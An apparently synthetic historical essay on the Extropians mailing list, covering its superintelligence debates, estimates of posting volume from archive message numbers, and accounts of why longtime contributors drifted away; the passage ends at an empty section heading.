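# The decline of the Extropians mailing list and where its superintelligence debates went

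## The Extropians list and its debates on superintelligence

The Extropians email list began in 1991 and belonged to the Extropy Institute, a small Californian nonprofit. Its subscribers were mostly transhumanists, people who believe humans should use technology to go beyond their present limits. They argued about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them), nanotechnology, gun laws, whether governments should exist, and what would happen once somebody built a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task.

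Bostrom (2005) wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the quality of the posts varied a great deal, but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. He was a regular participant and so not a neutral judge, though the variation in quality is easy to see in the archive. In 2003 the Institute replaced the list with extropy-chat, which still runs. In 2006 the Institute announced that it would close.

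### The Institute and the word

The Institute grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine whose first issue Max More and Tom Bell published in 1988. More was a British philosopher who had moved to California and changed his name from O'Connor, and Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), by an AI researcher who liked several Extropians but disliked much of their politics, puts the issue's print run at 50 copies. Accounts disagree about when More and Bell founded the Institute, with Bostrom giving 1992 and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* giving 1990. If Bostrom is right, the list is older than the organisation that ran it. More later recalled, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that two graduate students with no money had started the Institute.

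By 1997 the Extropy Institute had a members' newsletter, a conference series called Extro, and dues of $30 a year for Americans. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) describes the email list as the Institute's most popular service.

"Extropy" is a made-up opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More defined it in that notice, roughly, as how much intelligence, order, vitality, variety and room for growth a system has, but it was not meant as a quantity to be calculated. The Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, a later statement of the philosophy, describes the word as a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish and denies that it names a real force.

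An earlier version of that statement went out to subscribers on 25 July 1996, when More (1996) posted *The Extropian Principles*. It had five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order is the political one. It stands for free markets and voluntary arrangements in place of central planning, and it separated extropians from other transhumanists. When a subscriber asked for the difference in a word or two, Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, replied that extropianism adds something like anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can do the work of the state. Every extropian was therefore a transhumanist, but not the other way round. (More later dropped "spontaneous order" for the milder "open society".)

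### How the list worked

In the 1990s, a subscriber to the Extropians list sent a message to one address, and a program called Majordomo sent a copy to everybody. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, McFadzean (1996), the list's manager, posted the instructions he sent to new subscribers. The program altered the header of each message so that replies went to the whole list, and anyone who wanted to answer only the writer had to type in the address by hand. Replies under the same subject line formed a thread.

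The list had no votes, scores or front page to rank posts, so a careful essay could arrive between a joke and a news clipping. Readers sorted posts by author and subject line. In the instructions, McFadzean encouraged writers to use subject prefixes such as PHIL:, SCI: or CHAT:, and asked them to use META: for posts about the list itself.

As a matter of etiquette, members were expected to quote sparingly, take quarrels off the list and refrain from posting "me-too" messages. This was meant to protect the signal-to-noise ratio, their term for the share of posts worth reading. A private legal code covered insults, with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator to hear appeals. The list was also not meant for debating the basics. Anyone who defended socialised medicine, or a natural death at sixty, could expect other members to refute them and then ignore them.

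McFadzean was already warning about heavy traffic in 1996. The archive's subject index, *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages in a folder whose threads date it to August 2000, or about 53 a day. Subject lines such as "How to build a Mind" and "No nanotech before AI" appear alongside others on soy safety, the Brady gun law, oil reserves, Burning Man, new planets and Stephen King's serial e-book. Some subscribers took the list as a digest, which bundled many posts into one email but left them just as much to read.

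The list was private for its first five years. Subscribers needed the writer's permission to forward a post, and there was no public archive. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, saw two advantages in this. People could speak with some confidence that their employers would not find out, and some subscribers felt freer to share copyrighted articles, though he found the second reason dubious. He also thought that, as a result, anything of value from those years was "essentially lost".

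More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, confirmed the next day that no archive of the first five years existed, and suggested that people repost their most significant old messages. Finney (1996), however, mentioned in *Re: The Extropian Principles* that he had joined in August 1991, had kept his own archives and had been reading very old posts that day. Still, a historian studying what subscribers said about superintelligence before July 1996 has to rely on printed essays and memory, and people's memories of arguments they took part in deserve some suspicion.

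### The regulars

In a reply to *The Extropian Principles*, Hanson (1996) doubted that a creed held the subscribers together. He guessed that technical understanding, excitement about the future and a willingness to think carefully about it united them. That fits the people who matter most to the later story, several of whom had little interest in the Institute itself.

More was the Institute's president in the 1990s. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer who is married to him, held the post by 2005.

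Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught teenager when he joined, and he cared more about creating superintelligence than about any other Extropian goal. He was also impatient. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) told a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful. He complained that others on the list had talked about contacting the man but none of them had done it. Three years later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how organisations like the Extropy Institute had found their founders, funders and volunteers. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins.

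Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI research, kept asking the enthusiasts to specify a mechanism. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at the London School of Economics, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more respectable to academics. Bostrom called Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden, a "walking encyclopedia".

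According to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer interested in cryptography, announced a separate list called "everything" in January 1998. Its subject was modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real. Robert Bradbury, a programmer who had turned to research on ageing, worked out on paper what a computer the size of a solar system might look like.

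### The questions about superintelligence

Much of the argument used the word "singularity", which itself caused difficulty. In *The Extropian Principles*, More used it to mean a time when everything is so different, and changing so fast, that nobody today can accurately foresee life beyond it. He noted that only some extropians expected one.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who had popularized the term "singularity", joined a long discussion of it in September 1998. A selection of fifteen posts from that discussion survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge reduced his view to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. Hanson had hoped to debate something more definite and gave up in mock surrender, writing that on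 this account "singularity" meant only that superhumans would bring big changes.

Finney also questioned whether posthumans would be unknowable. People often said that humans would understand posthumans no better than insects understand humans. Finney pointed out that a butterfly predicts people well enough to get out of their way, so humans might manage some simple predictions about minds far above their own.

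How fast would a singularity come? Vinge divided the possibilities into no singularity at all, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within hours, days or weeks, and a "very hard" one stood at the top of his list of likelihoods. Hanson went after a piece of arithmetic in Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which dates from 1996. Suppose computers as able as human researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and need two years to double their speed. The next doubling also takes them two years of their own thinking time, but they now think twice as fast, so on the calendar it takes one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

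2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, on paper, computing power is infinite.

Hanson replied that the history of computing showed no such link. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but hardware's doubling time had not shrunk to match. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback, not to make a forecast. He estimated that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after a machine of transhuman ability existed. Hanson had earlier granted, for the sake of argument, that total computer power might come to drive the economy, and had calculated that world output would then double about every two years. Their disagreement about speed was therefore very large, and it was fairly precise, unlike most disputes on the list.

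In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge had considered whether people could control an AI smarter than its makers by confining it or building rules into it. Yudkowsky's plans for a "seed AI" made the question more pressing. Goertzel describes the seed AI as a modestly intelligent program that can make itself smarter and smarter by changing its own code. Whatever goals the programmers gave it would have to survive those changes. Yudkowsky later used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are designed to stay good for humans as it improves itself.

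Not everybody in the extropian world saw human control as the goal. Hans Moravec, a roboticist the Extropians admired, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people were going to be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what mattered in the long run was what remained.

Another proposed route to superintelligence was uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer and running it there. The usual method, as Bostrom's history describes it, is to scan a brain in enough detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and emulate the whole structure on a powerful computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would follow if this worked before anyone learned to write a human-level AI from scratch. He argued that uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, so their numbers would rise and wages would fall, even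 as total wealth grew. The question for the list was which technology would arrive first and how much the order mattered.

Subscribers discussed the risk of extinction alongside nearly every technology they hoped for. Nanotechnology that could repair a frozen brain could also mass-produce weapons. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* (1998) stated the worry in its most general form. It argued that because the universe shows no sign of other advanced civilisations, something must stop dead matter from developing into a species that spreads among the stars. Humanity may already have passed that obstacle, or may still face it.

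In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec asked whether people could know that they were not living in a simulation. If later minds have enough computing power to re-create the past in detail, and do so many times, a person who seems to be living in the twentieth century may well be in one of the re-creations.

Subscribers also discussed how large a single mind could get. They called a computer with the mass of a giant planet a Jupiter brain. In his essay *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Sandberg examined how such a computer would be limited by the energy it needs, the heat it must shed and the time a signal takes to cross it. Bradbury's Matrioshka brain was larger still. It was a set of computing shells nested around a star like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it.

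### Chronology

The public record of the list has a gap. According to a commenter under the LessWrong post *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the copy of the older archive on Wei Dai's website ends about a year and a half before the extropy-chat archive begins. The dates for SL4, SIAI, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong come from Rice's timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The Extropians list begins, as a private list |
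| July 1996 | The list moves to a new server and its public archive begins |
| 6 February 2000 | First email on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), Yudkowsky's moderated list for the most radical future technologies |
| July 2000 | Founding of SIAI |
| 2003 | Extropy-chat replaces the Extropians list |
| May 2006 | The Extropy Institute announces its closure; extropy-chat continues |
| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias, a group blog on which he and Yudkowsky become the main writers |
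| February 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong, a community blog with voting |

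## How far activity on the list fell

A subscriber who said the Extropians list had declined could have meant that it carried fewer posts, that fewer of its posts dealt with extropian subjects, or that the people he used to read had stopped writing. The number of posts could rise even as the list declined in the other two ways, for example if a few of the best writers left and everybody else argued twice as much about gun control. Later impressions tend not to distinguish among these meanings. For instance, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a web explorer whose maker had understood that the original list "kinda fizzled out".

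### The number of posts

The archive has no table of yearly traffic, but its message numbers allow a rough estimate. Each message in the main web copy has a number in its address, and the numbers appear to rise in sequence. The difference between two messages' numbers, divided by the days between them, therefore gives an approximate daily rate. More's (1998) *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, which announced a reorganisation on 29 May 1998, is number 24,298. A short reply he sent on 16 June 1999 is number 39,385. That makes 15,087 posts in 383 days, or about 39 a day.

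The table repeats the calculation for later posts, which have nothing in common except a known number and date. In one, Case (2000) calls the light-speed barrier a myth, while *#Extropy Chat* (Astralos, 2002) invites everybody to an online chat.

| Period | Posts | Days | Posts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 1998 to 16 June 1999 | 15,087 | 383 | 39 |
| 16 June 1999 to 27 April 2000 | 18,600 | 316 | 59 |
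| 27 April to 10 August 2000 | 7,767 | 105 | 74 |
| 10 August 2000 to 13 January 2001 | 9,467 | 156 | 61 |
| 13 January to 6 October 2001 | 18,463 | 266 | 69 |
| 6 October 2001 to 28 May 2002 | 13,212 | 234 | 56 |
| 28 May to 8 August 2002 | 3,736 | 72 | 52 |
| 8 August to 25 October 2002 | 4,549 | 78 | 58 |
| 25 October to 26 December 2002 | 2,777 | 62 | 45 |
| 24 February to 9 May 2003 | 4,437 | 74 | 60 |

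The list averaged about 62 posts a day from June 1999 to January 2001, 69 from then until October 2001, and 55 from then until August 2002. If the numbering started with the public archive in late July 1996, the average for the first 22 months was 36, which would mean that traffic nearly doubled around the turn of the century. It then fell a little.

Two checks on these figures give lower rates. The index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, gives 53 messages a day, while the serial numbers imply 74 just before 10 August and 61 just after. A different set of numbers, from the spring of 2001, runs from 1,324 on 23 March (Clements 2001) to 3,158 on 26 April, or 54 messages a day, while the main series gives 69 for that period.

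Both checks give lower figures. August 2000 and April 2001 may have been slow months, or the main series may include duplicates (some subject lines in the August index are complaints about duplicate messages). The total looks about right, though. The main series had reached 117,956 by 26 December 2002, and a new series started around the new year had reached 7,910 by 9 May 2003. Together they make roughly 126,000, and the explorer holds about 130,000 messages from the old list. The explorer draws on the same archive, which weakens this check, but the match still suggests that the numbers don't skip much.

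It seems safest to assume that any one daily figure could be off by a fifth or more, so the dip from 69 to 55 is barely larger than the assumed error.

Two changes in how the list worked also affect the comparison. The reorganisation of 1998 created a second list for paying members, so the public archive may be missing some of their later conversation. By May 2002 the list also limited how much one person could post, and such a limit lowers the total even if nobody has lost interest. In the thread *Re: META: List Overposting*, Dossy (2002) quotes another subscriber, Lee Daniel Crocker, defending the limit as a crude way of improving quality.

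### The missing months of 2003

The old list was still busy in the spring of 2003. Wei Dai's copy of the old archive includes a message from 9 May 2003, in which Plumm (2003) disputed a low estimate of civilian deaths in Iraq. The archive software generated the page twelve minutes after he sent the message, so it was still running normally that day. The gap between the two public archives therefore cannot be the year and a half that Adrian Tymes, who posted on both lists, reported to the explorer's maker.

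If extropy-chat began in October 2003, the gap is under five months. At 60 posts a day, at most about 9,000 messages are missing. The gap covers only the last months of the old list, so it does not hide a long decline in posting before then.

The clear fall in volume came after the move. *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006), the 3 May 2006 message announcing that the Institute would close, is number 26,625 in the archive of the new list, extropy-chat. Assuming the numbering began on 1 October 2003, that is an average of about 28 posts a day. The average would be 24 if it began the day after Plumm's message, or 31 if it began in January 2004. In each case, the new list carried about half the traffic of the old one.

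The list became quieter still after May 2006. The explorer grew from 130,000 messages to 256,000 when its maker added extropy-chat, so the newer list accounts for about 126,000. Of these, 26,625 had been sent by May 2006, which leaves about 99,000. If the explorer covers the whole newer archive up to 2026, that is about 14 a day over two decades. Traffic in any particular year, including recent ones, could be well above or below that average.

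Even 14 messages a day is more than the list averaged in one week of 1994. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, Wilson (1994) forwarded one of the statistics reports that the list software used to send out to Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. The report listed 24 messages from 21 people, none of whom had posted more than twice, so there can hardly have been a conversation. Its heading covers 23 May to 3 June, which is twelve days, but its averages are calculated over seven. Wilson joked to a Cypherpunk called Tim that the Extropians list had "quieted down" since Tim left.

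One report cannot show how long the quiet lasted or what caused it, and a technical fault would look much the same. The list had grown from perhaps three posts a day in 1994 to more than thirty in the later 1990s, so a subscriber who had been there in 1994 had some reason not to treat a quiet period as the end.

### The share of posts on extropian subjects

Brian Atkins, by then a director of the Singularity Institute, posted a complaint titled *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians* (Atkins, 2001) on 26 April 2001, when the list was close to its busiest. He had called on the "apparently few actual Extropians" left to educate the newcomers and trolls. When another subscriber told him to lighten up, he answered with two lists of subject lines.

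Atkins compared 26 subject lines from 1996 with 26 from the weeks before he wrote, in 2001. The 1996 sample includes "The Great Filter", "Darwinian Extropy", "Strange Matter as Planetary Warfare" and "Government is a form of Spontaneous Order". At least four of its lines are clearly about AI or the singularity, among them "Controlling AI" and "The SI That Ate Chicago" (SI is short for superintelligence). The 2001 sample includes "Gun Control & Crime", "Re: Fluoridation?", "Dead Chickens: The Cluck Stops Here" and about five lines on NASA and space travel. None is clearly about superintelligence, and the closest is "RoboDog Kills Man". Atkins concluded that the mailing list had become little more than a place to chat about current events.

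Atkins chose the examples behind this striking contrast. He wrote that he had "randomly ripped" the older ones from roughly the first fifth of the 1996 posts, but he added that there were many more good subjects from that year, which suggests the sample wasn't random. He was also drawing on the first weeks of the public archive, when people were discussing More's newly posted *Extropian Principles*. Four of the 26 lines come from one conversation, the thread "Thinking about the future..." and three AI titles that came out of it. He gave no method for the 2001 list.

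The same contrast can be found within a single month. From the August 2000 index, someone could pick "First step toward uploading?" and "Molecular Computing" to show that the list was thriving, or "dem dang otters" and "truck tech" to show the opposite. Atkins backed off a little in the same message, saying that it was "not that bad" and that there were still plenty of good threads, though he could see the list shifting.

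His complaint came more than four months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the posts about war and terrorism that later filled the list cannot have started the drift. Guns had caused friction for some time. In January 2001 Butler (2001) described the running fight between two subscribers, Mike Lorrey and Joe Dees, as "rather a set-piece by now", and invited a newcomer to talk about something less controversial, "like Friendly AI or whether philosophy is obsolete". The joke depended on readers still thinking of Friendly AI as a normal subject for the list.

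Anders Sandberg improved on Atkins by counting every message. On 5 October 2001 he stopped posting, so as not to distort the result, and sorted each incoming message by its relevance to extropianism or transhumanism. He reported the results the next day in *META: List Focus* (Sandberg, 2001). Of the 117 posts in his sample, nine were clearly extropian, meaning that they expressed ideas and values in line with the principles. Another 22 were somewhat related, a generous category that included new technology, economics, social life among transhumanists and ways of treating motion sickness. Another 83 were mostly politics, terrorism, religion, semantics, technical details and banter.

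The three counts of 9, 22 and 83 add up to 114, three short of the total of 117 posts. Sandberg gave the last group as 70.1% of the total, which would be 82 posts, whereas 83 is 70.9%. If the three missing posts also belong in that group, its share is 73.5%. Despite these discrepancies, about a quarter of the messages had some connection to the list's subject, and fewer than one in twelve had a strong one.

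Other problems are harder to correct. Sandberg judged every post himself, and he already thought the list had lost its focus. He acknowledged that his categories might be biased, that the world situation might have affected the results, and that his own silence removed a prolific poster who presumably wrote on topic more than most. He did the count 24 days after the attacks, on what seems to have been an unusually busy day, with 117 posts when the list had been averaging about 69 a day. If all the extra messages were about the war, the clearly extropian share on an ordinary day would have been closer to 13% than 8%.

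Sandberg's count cannot show that on-topic posting fell, because nobody had made the same count in 1996, but the volume figures help a little. Sandberg found 31 posts that were at least somewhat on topic. Between 1996 and 1998 the whole list averaged about 36 posts a day, and some of those must have been banter too (one of Atkins's own 1996 examples is about More's article in *Muscle & Fitness*). So the number of relevant posts in a day may hardly have changed. A subscriber might have found about as much to read in October 2001 as in 1997, but without a perfect filter had to get through 86 other messages to find it.

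Sandberg minded the politics itself less than how ordinary it was. He wrote that in practically every case people gave the same opinions as on any other mailing list, and nobody applied extropian ideas to the situation or asked how it affected extropian hopes. From the emails alone, he would have taken the list for a social forum for employees of a big technology company. He described it as a big, noisy list with a small extropian list inside it, which was too small to keep its own discussions going. Many of the most extropian posts were copies of things published elsewhere, and one post that would have counted as extropian was by Jaron Lanier, whom Sandberg considered one of the movement's main critics.

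Sandberg urged others to repeat the experiment, on the live list or in the archive. A handful of posts from 2003 fit his description, though they are no substitute for repeating it. In February, *time magazine article* (spike66, 2003) reproduced a report from a conference where the inventor Ray Kurzweil said he expected to live a thousand years. In April, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes, 2003) gave the programme of a transhumanist conference. Both posts were on topic, and both brought in material from outside the list's own discussions. In the archive, the next message after each one is from a thread about Iraq.

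### Who was still posting

Sandberg analysed the list's traffic again in August 2002, this time by mapping who replied to whom (*List sociograms*, Sandberg 2002). Each person was a dot, larger for those who posted more and coloured by how many new threads they had started. A line joined two people if one had answered the other, and repeated answers made the line stronger. The program made connected dots attract each other and all dots repel each other until the forces balanced, so people who often exchanged replies ended up close together.

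The map for 1 August showed five people in a heated exchange, with a few smaller clusters around them. A larger map, made from January's data, had a core of heavy posters, then a ring of regulars, then a scattering of occasional posters. Sandberg had ported the program to a virtual-reality room at his university, and was delighted that he could stand inside the map and move people around. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, nearly always ended up in the centre.

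Sandberg concluded that activity on the list was centralised but that "power" was not, because several influential members, such as Greg Burch, were outside the core. He based the claim about activity on the data, but the claim about power on his own opinion of who was influential. He warned that the January data left out or underestimated quite a few people. He had no map from the 1990s for comparison, so the core may always have looked like that.

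Sandberg's maps do help explain why the total held up. When a small group writes much of the traffic and mostly answers itself, an influential member who posts once a week can leave without noticeably changing the daily count. The maps also complicate the idea of noise, because one of the two people he named as linking the clusters on his 1 August map was a subscriber known as Spike. Two of the 26 subject lines that Atkins cited as examples of decline are jokes about Spike, and when Bradbury (2001), in *Re: META: List Focus*, suggested a separate list for social chatter, he joked that Spike would write half of it.

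Some of the best-known longtime contributors were still posting to the list very late. On 26 December 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) argued there that the United States clearly wanted a war with Iraq and would manufacture an excuse if it could not find one. This was the kind of post Sandberg had complained about. By then Yudkowsky had been running his own list, SL4, for nearly three years.

Wei Dai's record is similar. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists him as active on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. The timeline mainly includes threads he started and will miss many of his replies, so his actual periods of activity could be longer. He seems to have used both the Extropians list and SL4 for a while, then stopped using the Extropians list at about the time it was replaced.

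Tymes, too, doubts that there was a sharp break in 2003. He told the explorer's maker that most of the names that appeared most often on the old list would probably appear on the new one. He offered this as a suspicion for others to test, which they can now do with the explorer. It has a page for each author, rebuilds threads, tags messages by subject, and sorts them into labelled groups by similarity of wording. Its first version, which covered only the old list, had about 2,000 authors. Someone could use these tools to find the month each regular of 1997 last posted, calculate the share of messages that mentioned AI each year, or repeat Sandberg's count on a dull week in 1998.

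Such counts would need care. The tags depend on keywords, so a joke about AI gets the same tag as an argument about it, and a subscriber who changed addresses may appear as two people. Dates can also be wrong because they come from senders' clocks. The folder for August 2000 has messages dated 1996 and 2036.

The years before July 1996 are a worse problem, because some older members thought the list was at its best then. In 1996 More said that there was no archive for those years. When Yudkowsky later compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of the messages himself and believed at least two others did too. Presumably he had meant in 1996 that there was no public archive. Unless one of those private copies becomes public, nobody else can check whether the early list was as good as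 its members remembered.

In the years that can be checked, the fall in volume fairly clearly came last. Traffic rose by more than half between 1998 and 2001, stayed near 55 or 60 posts a day into the spring of 2003, and halved only on the new list. Complaints about subject matter had begun at least two years before that, when traffic was at its height, most likely because extropian posts were being crowded out while their number stayed roughly level. The withdrawal of the old contributors is harder to date. Atkins thought that most of the real Extropians had gone by April 2001, but he was angry when he wrote that, and Yudkowsky and Dai were still there. Some regulars seem to have stayed subscribed for years after they began taking their serious arguments elsewhere, which a count of posters would not show.

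## Why regular contributors left

On 2 May 2002, Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant who had been in the movement since the late 1980s, told the Extropians list that most of the people who began it had moved on. In *Re: Latest twist in Dr. Antinori's story* (Newstrom, 2002), he complained that the fringe now seemed to outnumber everyone else and that members argued more about when to start killing people than about life extension.

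James Rogers, who had been on the list since at least early 1997, answered him an hour later. Rogers still saw many former members in person and shared an office with one. His reply, *Past Extropians* (Rogers, 2002), gives two explanations for their silence that are somewhat hard to reconcile.

### Departure and drift

When Rogers joined, core contributors steered discussions in extropian directions, and newer members followed. In the couple of years before he wrote, the number of experienced members who still took part had dropped "to near zero". Most of the core contributors in 2002 preferred subjects only loosely connected to extropianism, so new subscribers saw very little extropian discussion. Some presumably left, since many other lists covered the same subjects. Those who stayed learned from the existing posts that the list was for news and politics, and wrote about those. This made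 the list duller for the remaining experienced members, and more of them stopped writing, which left the next newcomers with even fewer examples to follow.

Rogers said that the drift reinforced itself but did not spell out every step, so what newcomers learned from the posts they saw is an inference. Other members' messages support some of the steps. By about October 2000, Robert Bradbury had stopped taking the list by email because he was tired of deleting most of it. In 2001 he reported that friends he sent there soon unsubscribed for the same reason. He resubscribed for short periods when a subject interested him very much, such as whether we are living in a simulation, which suggests that more threads of that kind would have kept him.

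A small exchange in October 2001 shows how hard it was to start such threads. After Sandberg counted the off-topic posts, Spike Jones, the list's best-known joker, proposed a week without politics and offered everyone a spreadsheet that calculated gravity at different depths inside the Earth. Sandberg replied that jokes were hardly the main problem, and that the spreadsheet sounded like the engineering calculations that had made the list fun in the old days. But he had no time to look at it, having spent the afternoon on a geometry problem of his own.

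Rogers's account does not make clear who caused the drift. Mike Lorrey, a long-standing member, said that he and others had changed the subject on purpose. Lorrey (2001) wrote in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians* that many of the topics of 1996 had since become ordinary news or got stuck in politics, and that people who opposed new technology were a huge threat to everything the list had talked about. He named Spike Jones and Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice-president, among those who were turning to present-day activism. Samantha Atkins, another regular, objected to his comparing their situation to a concentration camp, and warned against rushing off to "do something" without a good idea of what they wanted. Lorrey was surely right that some old subjects had reached the newspapers, but that does not explain why members discussed them in the same way as everybody else, which was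 Sandberg's complaint.

Something also had to start the loop. People were leaving over noise well before the years Rogers described. In December 1996 Kevin Kennedy, a subscriber for more than two years, wrote that he had recently received over fifty messages in a day and read perhaps two. He blamed the removal of the subscription fee, which had opened the list to more people. Burch (1996), in *Re: List Filtration*, quoted him and asked him to stay. The list still grew for several more years. Presumably enough good new writers joined in the late 1990s to replace those who gave up, but too few did later.

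### Could anyone have stopped it?

In April 2001, Brian Atkins complained about the list and called for newcomers to be educated, which started an argument. Neal Blaikie answered that the list was an open forum, not a clique. He said Atkins could ignore posts he disliked, and if he wanted only people who thought like him, he could start his own list and make them take a test. Atkins replied that the worst offenders never noticed being ignored, so ignoring them gave them no feedback. He remembered when Extropians on the list wrote for one another and didn't spend half their time defending themselves against people who didn't want to understand. He also worried about appearances, because the Institute's next conference, Extro-5, would bring press attention and visitors.

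Blaikie's position suited a list whose principles praised spontaneous order, but ignoring bad posts doesn't produce good ones. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought a core group could save a list by starting excellent threads, keeping them active, and ignoring the chatter around them. He thought this would work much better than complaining, but he declined to do it himself because he had "some more actual work" to do.

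The advice was good, but it had the same problem as the gravity spreadsheet. The people best able to write such threads had other uses for their time, and whoever started one couldn't be sure the others would join in. Jones saw less need to rescue the list. He wrote that it was a forum for ideas about the future but also "an ongoing party of sorts", where many real-life friendships had begun. Members who came to socialize had little reason to leave in 2001, which may partly explain why the number of posts held up.

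### Graduation

Rogers also gave a more cheerful explanation. He thought the list had served for several years as a school where people becoming extropians developed a more thorough philosophy. Once they "graduate", he wrote, the list has far less to offer them.

Max More had said something similar three years earlier, when a subscriber inferred from the old members' silence that they were talking in private. More replied that some had probably got what they wanted from the list and others were busy. He was working about 80 hours a week himself, and Perry Metzger, who had started the list and had once been among the most prolific posters on the internet, was running a business. More added that email lists could be addictive and that some people on the list would probably have better lives if they posted less.

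People learned a great deal from the list. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: META: The List.*, said that it had educated him more than most university courses. He had joined in about 1992 and was still there when he wrote this, so people who learned a lot from the list did not always leave it.

Graduation doesn't fully explain the decline. Members would graduate from a perfect list too, just as students leave a good university every year without the university shrinking. The list declines only if it stops attracting people who can replace the graduates, and Rogers's first explanation is needed to account for that. He had also given evidence against graduation. In September 2001, in *Re: The endgame is near*, Rogers reported that many former members saw little value in the list at its current level of noise and had taken interesting discussions offline or to other venues, which suggests they still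 wanted the discussion. He rejected the idea that they had stopped talking because they were busy doing great things, saying that some were, but most were plodding along at whatever they had been doing before.

Rogers left a month after he wrote about graduation. In his farewell of 3 June 2002, *META: I'm Signing Off*, he said that two technology businesses were taking up most of his time and that the list no longer engaged him intellectually. He conceded that this might be "old-timer's syndrome", but said that the archives confirmed the change in the list's character. The only example he gave of something he had gained there was that Lee Daniel Crocker had been instrumental in reversing his view of the death penalty.

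### The gun quarrel

By contrast, Mike Lorrey and Joe Dees argued about gun control in January 2001, having set out their positions the previous autumn. Dees (2000), in *Re: GUNS: Why here?*, wanted to keep guns from children, criminals and the dangerously ill by requiring background checks on every sale at gun shows. He also wanted to stop dealers from posing as private collectors to buy a hundred of the same model each week. Lorrey (2000), in *Re: GUNS: Re: Why Here?*, wanted the government to enforce existing laws before it passed new ones. He said that the federal computer system for checking buyers crashed for days at a time, and that states caused wrongful refusals by adding non-violent convictions to the records. He also disputed a gun-control group's figures for children killed by guns.

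The gun debate also raised the question of who belonged on the list. In 1999 Dees told the list to count him out if free access to guns for violent criminals, children and the insane was a basic tenet of extropianism. In October 2000 Samantha Atkins asked where it was written that extropians had to be libertarians. Metzger answered that when he set up the list, libertarianism distinguished its members from other transhumanists. Newstrom (2000), in *Are Extropians Libertarian?*, supported him by citing the list's welcome message of December 1993, which put libertarian politics first among the members' shared interests, though he conceded that it might not be official policy. Anyone who argued for background checks could therefore end up defending his right to be on the list, which probably made the subject harder to drop.

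Discussion of guns did belong on the list, at least in principle. The best argument for it is in a message of 12 September 2000 whose archived copy has lost its author's name. The writer argued that guns are a dangerous technology, and that whether private people may own them is an early version of the question of whether private people may have nanotechnology, AI or uploading. The writer also connected abortion to the question of when an entity deserves protection, which would return when somebody wanted to switch off a computer that might have a mind. Drug laws, in the same argument, bear on whether uploads will be free to adjust their own moods. The writer expected future technologies to be so easy to use at home that controlling them might require a highly invasive surveillance state.

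Lorrey and Dees were mostly arguing about something narrower. Butler, who had called their dispute a set-piece, agreed that how people handled guns was relevant to more dangerous tools, but said this fight was producing little that was new. He had set his mail program to discard Dees's messages, and regretted it. Such filters made the list bearable for individual readers, but meant that people in the same discussion no longer all saw the same messages.

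Burch described the damage more generally in *META: Some Thoughts on List Governance* (Burch, 2001). He compared the list to a commons, a shared pasture that each farmer has reason to overgraze. Posting was free, nothing slowed an angry exchange, and a bad one could put off much of the membership. Later, someone who had missed it would raise the subject again. Burch, who as an officer of the Institute had some reason to defend the list, nonetheless called this outbreak mild compared with earlier "gun battles" and insisted that the great majority of regular posters kept the discussion at a high level.

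Neither Burch nor Butler named anyone who had left over guns. Sandberg vaguely remembered fierce gun debates from around 1992, so the list had grown despite having them for most of its existence. The debates may have become less rewarding by October 2000, when Brian Williams told another member that most of the serious gun discussion had moved to a separate list. Lorrey and Dees were still arguing on the main list in August 2001, by then about what gun-control groups really wanted to ban.

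### After 11 September

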